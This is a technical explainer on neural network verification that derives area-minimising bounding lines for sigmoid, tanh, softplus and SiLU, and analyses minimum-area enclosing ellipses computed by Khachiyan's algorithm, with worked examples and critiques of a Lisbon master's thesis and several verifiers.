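# Bounding nonlinear activation functions in neural network verification: area-minimising lines and enclosing ellipses

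## Why a verifier must enclose each activation function

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given region. A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds further numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting sum. Training chooses the weights and biases, and verification treats them as fixed.

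Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the task as an implication. For a network f, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier must show that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

In image classification, X might be the set of all images whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most a small ε, and Y the set of all outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. A proof then shows that the network classifies every image in X correctly.

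Running the network on many test inputs cannot prove that a property holds, because the region contains infinitely many points and a violation may lie between the ones tried. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competing program, SobolBox, that works in roughly this way. It samples inputs, searches around the promising ones for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because the true range may be wider than the range found. A proof needs a range that contains every possible output, even if that range is wider than the true one.

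### One interval through two neurons

Take a layer with a single input x, which may lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and two neurons. The first has weight 2 and bias 0; the second has weight 1 and bias 1. Before activation they hold

z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x + 1,

so z₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and z₂ over [0, 2]. These ranges are the neurons' pre-activation intervals, and the usual notation for such an interval is [l, u]. Suppose both neurons apply the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs from 0 towards 1. Because it only ever rises, its values at the two ends give its range: the first neuron's output a₁ lies in [0.119, 0.881] and the second's, a₂, in [0.500, 0.881]. Let the network finish by computing y = a₁ − a₂.

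Applying the weights and biases loses no precision here. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (z₁, z₂) moves along a straight segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which a verifier can store exactly. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a region with flat faces still has flat faces after a layer applies its weights and biases. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, represent regions as star sets, each consisting of a centre, a list of directions, and linear conditions on how far one may move along each direction. A layer's weights and biases change the centre and the directions but not the conditions.

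But after the sigmoid is applied, the pair (a₁, a₂) traces a curve from (0.119, 0.500) to (0.881, 0.881), which no finite list of linear equations and inequalities can describe. The next layer would have to take this curve as its input.

### Straight pieces and curves

The most common activation function in verification research, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, partly avoids the difficulty. It returns max(0, x), so its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If a neuron's pre-activation interval lies wholly on one side of zero, the function is linear there. If the interval straddles zero, Antal and colleagues' exact method cuts the set in two, sets the neuron's value to zero on the negative part and leaves the other part unchanged. Both parts are again star sets, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. One can also write the cuts as yes-or-no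 variables, which turns verification into a mixed-integer linear program, as Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) note in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*.

The verifier can avoid the cuts by enclosing the bent graph in a triangle, defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). On [−2, 2], the last inequality becomes y ≤ x/2 + 1. The triangle contains some input-output pairs that no ReLU produces, but no smaller convex region contains the graph.

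A smooth function such as the sigmoid remains curved on each piece of a divided interval, so a verifier needs an enclosure however finely it divides the interval. The shape of the enclosure should depend on how the function bends. A function is convex on an interval if a chord, the straight line between any two points of its graph, never passes below the graph, and concave if the chord never passes above it.

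| Function | Formula | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | convex, with two straight pieces |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | convex for x < 0, concave for x > 0 |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | convex for x < 0, concave for x > 0 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^x) | convex everywhere |
| SiLU (Swish) | x/(1 + e^(−x)) | convex between about −2.40 and 2.40, concave outside |

Softplus is easy to bound because it is convex. On any interval, the chord through its endpoints bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, so the lines that bound them depend on where the interval lies. On [0, 2] the sigmoid is concave, so the chord bounds it from below and a tangent bounds it from above. On [−2, 2] the chord crosses the curve at zero and bounds it from neither side. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound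 Propagation* (2025) therefore builds its sigmoid bounds case by case.

SiLU's second derivative is σ′(x)·(2 − x·tanh(x/2)), which changes sign where x·tanh(x/2) = 2, at about x = ±2.40. On an interval such as [−4, 4], SiLU is therefore concave, then convex, then concave again. It also falls before it rises, with a minimum of about −0.278 near x = −1.28. On [−3, 0] its endpoint values are −0.142 and 0, so a verifier that checked only the endpoints would miss the minimum. Liu and colleagues assume in their survey that activation functions never decrease, which is not true of SiLU.

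These functions are used in practice. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, point to Swish and its variants in the language model LLaMA and the object detector YOLOv4. The verification literature has nonetheless been "heavily skewed" toward ReLU, in Sharifi and Fazlyab's words, and the competition's benchmarks still favour it. Of the 25 benchmarks whose network types Ladner and colleagues tabulate, four include sigmoids.

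For ReLU networks, a verifier could in principle skip the enclosure and answer the question exactly. However, the problem is coNP-complete, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) sets out, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. For sigmoid and tanh, it is not known whether an exact algorithm exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that deciding such questions is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, which asks whether some procedure can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with the exponential function. The lecture notes, from April 2026, list its status as unknown. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that allowing a small tolerance in the answer makes the problem NP-complete for a class of activation functions that includes sigmoid, tanh,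 softplus and Swish, so its difficulty is then comparable to that of the ReLU problem.

### What an enclosure can and cannot prove

The reachable set of a network is the set of all outputs it can produce from inputs in X. A practical verifier computes an over-approximation, or enclosure, which is a simpler set that contains the reachable set. If the whole enclosure lies inside Y, so does the reachable set, and the property holds. If part of the enclosure falls outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real output.

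Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. Enclosures keep a verifier sound but make it incomplete. The competition's scoring also prioritises soundness, giving 10 points for a correct verdict, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong verdict. Some benchmarks exist only to catch unsound verifiers. SAT ReLU, for instance, encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks whose correct verdicts are known beforehand.

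The two-neuron network shows how an enclosure can be too loose to prove a true property. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0.1. It holds because 2x never exceeds x + 1 on [−1, 1] and the sigmoid is increasing, so a₁ never exceeds a₂ and y never exceeds 0. A verifier that keeps only the two output intervals pairs the largest a₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest a₂, which occurs at x = −1. This gives the bound y ≤ 0.881 − 0.500 = 0.381, which is above 0.1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

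Sloping lines preserve some of the link to x. On their respective intervals the sigmoids satisfy

a₁ ≤ 0.528 + 0.204z₁ and a₂ ≥ 0.500 + 0.190z₂.

Substituting z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x + 1 gives y ≤ −0.162 + 0.218x, which is at most 0.056. This bound proves the requirement y ≤ 0.1 but not the requirement y ≤ 0.05, although both are true.

Slack in the bounds on one layer loosens the bounds on later layers. Suppose y feeds another sigmoid neuron through a weight of 5. The true pre-activation interval of that neuron is about [−1.92, 0]. The verifier obtains [−2.36, 0.28] if it uses lines above and below both earlier sigmoids, and [−3.81, 1.90] if it uses plain intervals. On the true interval the sigmoid is convex, so its chord serves as an upper line. On [−2.36, 0.28] the chord still lies above the curve, but it leaves a larger gap over the longer interval. On [−3.81, 1.90] the curve rises above the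 chord towards the right-hand end, so the verifier must use a higher line. The added slack then passes to the next layer.

The effect is large in networks of realistic size. Kern and colleagues tested image classifiers with Swish neurons on 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attack that searches for misclassified variants found none for 61 of the images, and the best of five verification methods proved 24 of those safe. The attack may have missed violations for some of the other 37, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall to loose enclosures. But the paper's own method proved more properties on several other networks once it adjusted its lines, without changing the networks, so loose enclosures certainly account for some of the unproved properties.

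### Linear programs and cone programs

Once every activation function has an enclosure, finding the worst possible output becomes an optimisation problem whose type depends on the enclosure's shape. Bounding lines lead to a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each pair of lines must bound the function at every point of [l, u], which is how *Certified but Private* (2026) defines a linear relaxation.

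When each neuron has exactly one line above and one below, verifiers don't need a general solver. They replace each activation with whichever line is more pessimistic and work backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, as in the calculation of y ≤ −0.162 + 0.218x. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, this back-substitution gives the same bounds as solving the linear program, and is much faster. Before the verifier can draw a neuron's lines, it also needs that neuron's pre-activation interval, which it gets by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

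A second-order cone program also allows constraints that require the length of a vector of linear expressions to be no greater than another linear expression. Discs and ellipses fit this form, and they can give tighter bounds than separate intervals for each variable. For example, p + q can reach 2 when p and q each range over [−1, 1], but only √2, about 1.41, when the point (p, q) must lie in the unit disc.

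The curved boundary usually means the problem takes more computation to solve. A linear program attains its optimum at a corner of the feasible region, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner. It can also start from the previous answer when only the objective changes, which helps when a verifier needs upper and lower limits for hundreds of neurons over one region. A disc has no corners, and solvers for cone programs typically approach the optimum through the interior, solving a new system of equations at each step. They benefit less from an earlier answer. Back-substitution can't be applied directly either, because it uses one line above the function and one below, while an ellipse has a whole family of tangent lines.

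A master's thesis from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, Monteiro da Silva (2023), *Neural Networks Robustness Verification using Reachability Tools*, compares two ways to enclose an activation function. The first chooses straight lines that leave as little area as possible around the curve. The second fits an ellipse of least area around points sampled from the curve, then either keeps the ellipse as a constraint or derives two tangent lines from it. Monteiro da Silva used the ellipse for the sigmoid partly to save running time, and reported that the optimised lines fit the curve more closely. The thesis introduced this comparison but is well short of the present state of the art. Area-minimising lines remain a common choice in 2026, but Kern and colleagues use them only as a starting point and then tune the slopes for the network's output, because the lines that fit one neuron best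 may not give the tightest bound on that output.

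## Choosing lines that leave the least area

Many straight lines lie above a sigmoid on a given interval, and all of them are sound upper bounds. A verifier that keeps one line above and one below needs a rule for picking them. The area rule considers every line that stays on or above the activation function f throughout the pre-activation interval [l, u], and takes the one with the least area between itself and the curve. The lower line follows the same rule from below. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, a 2020 paper that introduced the verifier VeriNet, define the optimal upper line L in this way, as the one that minimises

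∫ₗᵘ (L(x) − f(x)) dx.

They say such lines are difficult to find because the integral is nonlinear and the line must stay on one side of the curve throughout the interval. For commonly used functions, though, the problem has a short solution.

### The height at the midpoint

Write the line as L(x) = ax + b and let m = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint of the interval. Then

∫ₗᵘ L(x) dx = a(u² − l²)/2 + b(u − l) = (u − l)(am + b) = (u − l)·L(m).

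The area under a line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint m, because tilting the line about that point adds a triangle on one side and removes an equal triangle on the other. The area under f doesn't depend on the line. Of all the lines that stay above f, the one lowest at m therefore leaves the least area between line and curve.

How low can it go? Let C be the concave envelope of f, the lowest concave function that lies above f on [l, u]. Its graph has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. A straight line is itself concave, so a line that lies above f must also lie above C, and its height at m is at least C(m). A concave function also has a supporting line at every interior point, meaning a line that touches it there and never passes below it. The supporting line at m has height exactly C(m), so no upper line leaves less area. By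 the same argument the best lower line supports the convex envelope V, the highest convex function below f, at the midpoint. The area between the two best lines is

(u − l)·(C(m) − V(m)).

Usually only one line supports the envelope at m, but if the envelope has a corner there, lines with a range of slopes leave the same area. For the ReLU on [−2, 2], these are the lower lines through the origin with slopes between 0 and 1. If the interval is not centred on zero, the tie disappears. The best lower line is y = x when u > |l|, because the midpoint is then positive, and y = 0 when u < |l|. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes this choice as the fixed heuristic in standard implementations of CROWN, a widely used back-substitution method.

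The region between V and C is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) observe in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that the region between any pair of bounding lines contains this hull, so a verifier that optimises over the hull can reach tighter bounds than one that propagates two lines. The area rule selects a pair of lines that meets the hull directly above and below the midpoint, but it does not recover the lost tightness.

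### Tangents, chords and lines from an endpoint

If f is concave on [l, u], it is its own concave envelope, and the best upper line is the tangent at the midpoint. Its convex envelope is the chord, which is therefore the best lower line. If f is convex, the chord goes above and the midpoint tangent below. In both cases the area between the lines is

(u − l)·|f(m) − (f(l) + f(u))/2|,

which takes three evaluations of the function.

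An S-shaped function needs more care when the interval contains its inflection point, so that l < 0 < u for sigmoid and tanh. Picture the string over the top again. It leaves the left endpoint in a straight line, because the curve sags beneath it on the convex side. It meets the curve at some point t on the concave side, where it must be tangent, and from there it follows the curve to u. The touching point satisfies

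f′(t) = (f(t) − f(l))/(t − l).

*Certified but Private* states in its appendix that, for the S-shaped functions it covers, this equation has exactly one solution other than l when l is nonzero, and that this solution is positive when l is negative.

The best upper line depends on where t lies relative to the midpoint m and the right endpoint u. If t lies beyond u, the envelope is the chord, so the chord is the best line. If t lies to the left of m, the envelope coincides with the curve at m, and the best line is the tangent there. Otherwise, m lies under the straight part of the envelope, and the best line extends that part. Henriksen and Lomuscio give two tests that determine which case applies for most intervals without solving for t.

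| Touching point | Best upper line | Test |
|---|---|---|
| t ≥ u | chord | the chord's slope is at most f′(u) |
| t ≤ m | tangent at m | at x = l, the tangent is no lower than f(l) |
| m < t < u | line from (l, f(l)) touching at t | both tests fail |

Only the last row requires root-finding. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the best lower line on [l, u] is the best upper line on [−u, −l] rotated 180° about the inflection point. The line 0.528 + 0.204z that bounded the first neuron in the two-neuron network came from the last row, with a touching point near 0.92.

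The chord can be a sound upper bound even on a mixed interval, where l < 0 < u. In the earlier example, on [−2.36, 0.28], it passes the first test because its slope of 0.183 is less than the sigmoid's slope of 0.245 at the right endpoint. LeCates and Wu, however, state that the chord crosses the sigmoid on every mixed interval and so cannot be a sound bound, and they always use the tangent drawn from an endpoint instead. In this example, the tangent from the left endpoint touches the sigmoid only at about 1.05, well outside the interval. It is still sound, but its slope is 0.192, and at the right endpoint it is 0.023 higher than necessary.

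For intervals that do need a root, Henriksen and Lomuscio use a simple iteration. Start with t₀ = u. Compute the slope s of the line from (l, f(l)) to (t₀, f(t₀)), find the point on the concave side where the curve has that slope, call it t₁, and repeat. Finding the point takes no search, because the derivatives of both functions have explicit inverses:

σ(t) = (1 + √(1 − 4s))/2 and tanh(t) = √(1 − s).

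Each new point is closer to the true touching point than the last, but never passes it. The tangent at each point is a valid upper line, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and lose only a little tightness. LeCates and Wu instead run a binary search over a precomputed table of sigmoid values. This search approaches the root from both sides, so an implementer has to make sure that any error in the final answer is towards u.

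Henriksen and Lomuscio derived the midpoint tangent by writing the area as a function of the tangent point and setting the derivative to zero. This gave the tangent point (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which they didn't simplify to (l + u)/2. The argument from the midpoint height gives the same point without differentiation, and it doesn't assume that the function is S-shaped.

SiLU shows why that matters. On [−4, 4] its curvature changes twice, so none of the rules for simpler curves applies directly. But it can be rewritten as

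SiLU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·tanh(x/2),

where the last term is zero at x = 0 and grows symmetrically in both directions. The line y = x/2 therefore lies below the curve and touches it at the midpoint, while the chord y = x/2 + 1.928 lies above it and meets it at both ends. These are the best two lines, and the area between them is 8 × 1.928, about 15.4.

### Two worked intervals

On [1, 3] the sigmoid is concave. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 0.7311, 0.8808 and 0.9526. The slope at the midpoint is 0.8808 × (1 − 0.8808) = 0.1050, so the upper line is

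y = 0.8808 + 0.1050(x − 2).

The chord has slope (0.9526 − 0.7311)/2 = 0.1108 and gives the lower line

y = 0.7311 + 0.1108(x − 1).

At x = 2 the tangent has height 0.8808 and the chord 0.8418. Multiplying the difference, 0.0390, by the width gives an area of 0.078 between the two lines. About a third of this area lies above the curve and the rest below.

The interval [−1, 2] for tanh contains the inflection point, and its midpoint is 0.5. The chord has slope 0.575, far steeper than the curve's slope of 0.071 at x = 2, so it cannot be the upper line. The tangent at the midpoint has slope 0.786. At x = −1 its height is −0.718, which is above tanh(−1) = −0.762, so it passes the test, and the upper line is

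y = 0.4621 + 0.7864(x − 0.5).

The lower line fails both of the mirrored tests. The chord is steeper than the curve at the left endpoint, where the slope is 0.420, and a tangent at 0.5 lies above the curve on its concave side. The best lower line must therefore pass through the right endpoint and touch the curve somewhere on the left. The mirrored iteration starts at −1, moves to −0.778 and then reaches −0.770, where it settles. The slope there is 0.5816, which gives

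y = 0.9640 + 0.5816(x − 2).

At the midpoint this line has height 0.0917. The upper line is 0.3704 higher there, so the area between the two lines over a width of 3 is 1.11.

### The line-fitting programs in the Lisbon thesis

Monteiro da Silva found such lines numerically. For the sigmoid, the thesis samples evenly spaced points xᵢ from the interval and solves for four unknowns, the slope and intercept of a lower line a₁x + b₁ and of an upper line a₂x + b₂. With h for the spacing between points, the program is

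minimise Σᵢ |(a₁xᵢ + b₁) − (a₂xᵢ + b₂)|·h

subject to a₁xᵢ + b₁ ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ a₂xᵢ + b₂ at every sample.

The printed objective adds b₂ when it should subtract b₂. Two further constraints keep the lower line at or below the curve at l and the upper line at or above it at u. These constraints are redundant if the samples include both endpoints.

The constraints already place the lower line beneath the upper one at every sample, so we can drop the absolute value, which makes the program linear. The samples are evenly spaced from l to u, so their average is m, and the sum of the gaps is proportional to the gap at m. The program is therefore the midpoint problem with the curve replaced by a finite set of points. It also separates into two programs of two unknowns each, because no constraint involves both lines. On [1, 3], the intended solution is the tangent and chord worked out above, which can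 be computed from three values of the sigmoid. The solver's line can differ slightly from the true tangent, because the constraints apply only at the samples and the line can cut the curve between them.

For softplus, Monteiro da Silva's thesis uses the chord as the upper line and places two lines below the curve instead of one. The program minimises the sum of the areas between each lower line and the curve, again over samples, and requires one line to pass through (l, f(l)) and the other through (u, f(u)).

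Those two equalities determine both lines. For the line through the left endpoint, the only free choice is the slope. Raising it brings the line closer to the curve everywhere to the right, but a slope above f′(l) makes the line cross the curve just after the endpoint. The best line is therefore the tangent at l, and by the same reasoning the other line is the tangent at u. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, so the two slopes are σ(l) and σ(u). With a finite sample, the solver returns nearly the same lines, but the gap between each endpoint and the nearest sample makes the line at l slightly too steep and the line at u slightly too shallow.

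Without the equalities the program would be useless, because it would minimise each line's area separately and choose the midpoint tangent for both. But keeping the lines apart by forcing them through the endpoints adds more area than necessary. On [−2, 2] the area between the curve and its chord is 1.12, and no convex enclosure can have less. The table gives the enclosure's area for three choices of lower line.

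| Lines below softplus on [−2, 2] | Area up to the chord |
|---|---|
| one tangent, at 0 | 1.74 |
| two tangents, at −2 and 2 (the thesis) | 1.52 |
| two tangents, at −1 and 1 | 1.25 |

The last row shows the midpoint rule applied to each half of the interval. This uses the same number of lines as the thesis and cuts the avoidable area from 0.40 to 0.13.

For SiLU, Monteiro da Silva fits one line above the curve by solving a program of the same kind with two unknowns, and uses an ellipse for the rest of the enclosure. The program's solution is the line that supports the concave envelope of the samples at the interval's midpoint. On [−4, 4], this line is the chord.

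None of these optimisation problems needed a solver. Monteiro da Silva reports that the ellipse route was two to three times faster than line fitting for softplus, and preferred it in the simulations for that reason. But the line-fitting times include solving an optimisation problem for each neuron, even though the answer is two tangents and a chord, so part of the gap comes from the implementation. The thesis does not separate the time spent fitting from the time spent afterwards, so the size of that part is unclear. Some of the advantage would probably remain without the solver, because the ellipse route gives two inequalities per softplus neuron while the fitted lines give three, and each extra inequality enlarges the problems that the verifier must solve in later layers.

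### The area rule in working verifiers

VeriNet had applied the area rule to sigmoid and tanh three years before the thesis. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested it on two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with sigmoid and one with tanh activations, each with 3,000 hidden neurons. VeriNet proved considerably more cases safe than DeepPoly, an earlier verifier that also bounds each neuron by two lines. Henriksen and Lomuscio thought the optimal lines were the most likely reason. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the lines, because the two programs also propagate their bounds differently and only DeepPoly allows for rounding error.

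Minimising area is a slightly odd choice for VeriNet, given how it propagates bounds. It propagates a single equation per neuron, using the lower lines, and adds an error term for each neuron equal to the largest vertical gap between its two lines. For tanh on [−1, 2], the gap between the area-minimising lines grows from 0.06 at the left to 0.68 at the right, so the error term is 0.68. Two parallel lines with the chord's slope would enclose more area, 1.22 instead of 1.11, but their gap would be 0.41 everywhere. Henriksen and Lomuscio do use parallel lines for ReLU neurons. On [−1, 3], these enclose an area of 3 instead of the minimum of 2, but reduce the largest gap from 1 to 0.75.

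Implementations of CROWN from 2026 use a slightly different rule on mixed intervals. According to *Certified but Private*, CROWN takes the line from the left endpoint whenever the touching point lies inside the interval, without first trying the midpoint tangent. LeCates and Wu do the same for the sigmoid. For tanh on [−1, 2], this makes almost no difference because the touching point, 0.46, is close to the midpoint, 0.5. On [−1, 4], the touching point is the same but the midpoint is 1.5, and the line from the endpoint leaves an area of 3.52 above the curve, compared with 1.65 for the midpoint tangent.

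*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, from 2025, uses the midpoint tangent and the chord for tanh on intervals where the function is wholly convex or wholly concave. For the sigmoid it uses a tangent at an endpoint instead, without giving a reason. On [1, 3] that raises the area from 0.078 to 0.172. A more serious fault is in its printed rule for tanh on mixed intervals, which takes the tangent at l as the lower line and the tangent at u as the upper one. These lines are sound on [−1, 2], though they enclose an area of 2.97. On [−0.5, 3] the lower line reaches 2.29 at the right endpoint, where tanh is only 0.995, so it is not a lower bound. The accompanying code may differ, but a verifier that implements the printed formula will be unsound.

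Kern and colleagues describe several ways that verifiers apply the area rule. Some programs use hand-derived formulas for particular functions. Others sample the curve and solve a linear program, much as the thesis does, or look up lines computed in advance. Their own program, SLiR, searches over slopes. For an upper line with slope a, it sets the intercept to the maximum of f(x) − ax over the interval, which is the lowest intercept that keeps the line from crossing below the curve. That maximum occurs either at an endpoint or at a point where the curve has slope a, so for sigmoid and tanh it can be found with a few evaluations. Gradient descent then adjusts the upper and lower slopes together to reduce the area.

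The midpoint argument simplifies this search. Once each line has been shifted, the upper line's height at the midpoint depends only on the upper slope, and the lower line's only on the lower slope, so there are two separate problems in one variable. The upper one computes

C(m) = minₐ maxₓ [f(x) − a(x − m)].

For fixed x, the bracket is linear in a, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. The search works even for functions with no convenient formula. For an S-shaped function, the tangent and chord rules make the search unnecessary.

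Kern and colleagues also offer some evidence that the choice of lines affects the bounds on a network's output. They compared SLiR's area-minimising lines with the hand-crafted starting lines of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes its lines, on two networks that classify digits, each with six layers of 500 neurons. Before either program tuned its lines for the output, SLiR proved 29 images safe on the sigmoid network and 16 on the tanh network, compared with 27 and 10 for α-CROWN. SLiR took about 200 seconds in total on each network, while α-CROWN took under 20. Kern and colleagues attribute α-CROWN's speed at this stage partly to its not using a gradient-based search for slopes. SLiR could also have skipped this search for sigmoid and tanh.

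## Building an ellipse around the curve and reading lines from it

The ellipse method in the Lisbon thesis starts with the same kind of samples as the line-fitting programs. Monteiro da Silva encloses these samples in the ellipse with the smallest area and draws two tangents to it, one above the curve and one below.

A centre c and a symmetric 2×2 matrix A with positive eigenvalues define an ellipse, which consists of the points z that satisfy

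(z − c)ᵀA(z − c) ≤ 1.

Its area is π/√(det A), so the smallest ellipse maximises det A. Moshtagh's *Minimum Volume Enclosing Ellipsoid* describes the MATLAB function that the thesis adapts. It gives the objective with the wrong sign, as minimising log(det(A)), but the function's algorithm solves the right problem. Any finite set of points that don't all lie on one line has exactly one smallest enclosing ellipse.

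### Reweighting the samples

The function uses a method that Khachiyan (1996), in *Rounding of polytopes in the real number model of computation*, analysed for points in any dimension. It searches for weights on the points, from which the ellipse follows. Call the samples z₁, …, z_N and give each a weight pᵢ, starting at 1/N. The weights always add up to 1, and they determine a mean and a covariance matrix:

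c = Σ pᵢzᵢ and S = Σ pᵢ(zᵢ − c)(zᵢ − c)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix supplies a measure of distance from the centre,

Dᵢ = (zᵢ − c)ᵀS⁻¹(zᵢ − c).

Dᵢ is a squared distance measured relative to the spread of the weighted points. If the samples form a long, flat cloud, a small step across the cloud counts for as much as a large step along it. The weighted average of the Dᵢ is always 2, the dimension of the plane. At the optimal weights, no sample has Dᵢ above 2, and every sample with nonzero weight has Dᵢ exactly 2 and lies on the boundary of the smallest ellipse.

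At each iteration, the algorithm finds the farthest sample, whose distance we can call D. It multiplies all the weights by 1 − β and adds β to the weight of that sample, where

β = (D − 2)/(3D).

For any choice of weights, every ellipse that contains the samples has area at least 2π√(det S), so the algorithm tries to maximise det S. Moving a fraction β of the weight to the farthest sample multiplies det S by (1 − β)²(1 + βD). Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the step size above.

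Todd and Yıldırım (2007) write the same step differently in *On Khachiyan's algorithm for the computation of minimum-volume enclosing ellipsoids*. They append a 1 to each point's coordinates, which raises the dimension to n = 3 and the largest distance to κ = D + 1. The step size becomes (κ − n)/(n(κ − 1)), as in the thesis. The method stops when κ ≤ (1 + ε)n, which is D ≤ 2 + 3ε in the notation used here.

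As an example, the algorithm is run on five points on the parabola y = x², at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights of 0.2, the mean is (0, 0.5), the variances are 0.5 in x and 0.175 in y, and the covariance is zero. The distances are 3.43 at the two ends, 0.86 at x = ±0.5 and 1.43 in the middle. The algorithm picks one of the ends and computes β = 0.139, which raises that point's weight to 0.311 and lowers the others to 0.172. Later steps raise the weights of the other end and the middle point. In the limit, the two ends and the middle point each have weight one third, and the points at x = ±0.5 have weight zero.

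Once the algorithm stops, the matrix A = S⁻¹/D gives an ellipse that passes through the farthest sample and contains all the others. Its area is πD√(det S), which is at most D/2 times the minimum. With ε = 0.01, the area is at most 1.5% above the minimum.

Moshtagh's function, and the version of it in the thesis, divide by 2 instead of D. The weighted average of the distances is 2, so the largest one stays above 2 until the weights are exactly optimal, and at least one sample lies slightly outside the returned ellipse. Li, in *Approximate Lowner Ellipsoid*, offers an alternative MATLAB program whose ellipse, unlike Moshtagh's, "actually circumscribes the input points". Todd and Yıldırım give a scaling of 2(1 + ε) for points in the plane, which is also slightly too small if D reaches 2 + 3ε. Later in the paper they tighten the stopping rule so that the two match. Monteiro da Silva dealt with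 misplaced ellipses by enlarging the semi-axes in steps set by hand.

The thesis's code also uses a different stopping rule, ending the loop when the weights change by less than a chosen tolerance between iterations. A small change implies that D is close to 2, because the step size is proportional to D − 2 near D = 2. However, the code never uses the final D to enlarge the ellipse.

### Iterations and their cost

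Ahipasaoglu, Sun and Todd (2006), in *Linear Convergence of a Modified Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, give an explicit upper limit on the number of iterations. For N points in the plane it is

84/ε + 12(ln 3 + ln ln N + 2).

With 100 samples and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 8,460 iterations, and increasing the samples to 10,000 adds only 8. Nearly all of the limit comes from the first term, so each extra digit of accuracy can take ten times as many iterations. This is a worst case, and a run may finish much sooner.

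Khachiyan's method finishes slowly because each step can only raise the weight of one point and scale down the rest. A sample that should end with no weight therefore loses it gradually, and the steps shrink as the method approaches the answer. Todd and Yıldırım analyse a version that can also take weight directly from a point, and remove the point altogether. The statistician Atwood had found the same version in 1973 for an equivalent problem in the design of experiments. Ahipasaoglu and colleagues proved that, near the solution, its iteration count grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, although the rate depends on the points. Todd and Yıldırım found that it needed 95–98% fewer iterations than Khachiyan's original on random problems in 10 to 30 dimensions, but they did not test planar curves.

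The amount of work in each iteration depends heavily on the implementation. Computing one distance Dᵢ takes a handful of multiplications once S⁻¹ is known, so the work should grow in proportion to the number of samples. The code in the thesis instead multiplies three matrices to form an N×N table and reads only the diagonal, so with 1,000 samples it computes a million entries and uses a thousand. It also stores the weights as the diagonal of another N×N matrix. The thesis's softplus timings, in which the ellipse was faster, therefore include avoidable work in both methods and are a poor guide to which shape is faster to compute.

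Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation*, study the same weight problem for large inputs. They analyse the computation needed to find which points touch the ellipse separately from the computation needed to calculate the weights accurately. Under a mild condition on the solution, once the touching points are known, Newton's method needs a number of steps that grows only with log log(1/ε). Finding those points remains the hard part, but for a single activation function they are often immediately clear from the geometry of the curve.

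### When a formula gives the ellipse

The ellipse is defined as the solution of an optimisation problem, which Khachiyan's algorithm solves iteratively. Monteiro da Silva writes that the ellipse comes "by arithmetic operations and not by an optimization problem", but this is true only of the tangents, once the ellipse is known.

For some curves, however, a formula does give the ellipse. Consider the parabola y = x² on [−1, 1]. Any ellipse that contains the arc must contain the triangle with corners (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), because all three corners lie on the arc. The smallest ellipse around a triangle is its Steiner ellipse, which MathWorld's *Steiner Circumellipse* describes as the only ellipse that passes through the three corners and has its centre at their mean. For corners z₁, z₂ and z₃ with mean c, its matrix satisfies

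A⁻¹ = (2/3) Σ (zᵢ − c)(zᵢ − c)ᵀ.

Here the centre is (0, 2/3), and the ellipse is

(3/4)x² + (9/4)(y − 2/3)² ≤ 1.

Does it contain the whole arc? Substituting y = x² and subtracting 1 from the left-hand side leaves

−(9/4)x²(1 − x²),

which is never positive on [−1, 1] and is zero only at the three corners. The ellipse therefore contains the arc, and no smaller ellipse can.

The same is true of every parabolic arc, on any interval. Shifting, stretching and a vertical shear can turn this arc into any other. These operations multiply all areas by the same factor, so they map the smallest ellipse around one arc to the smallest ellipse around the other. The third corner is always the point on the arc above the midpoint of the interval, where the tangent is parallel to the chord. It is the apex in the sense that it lies farthest from the chord, but it need not be the parabola's vertex.

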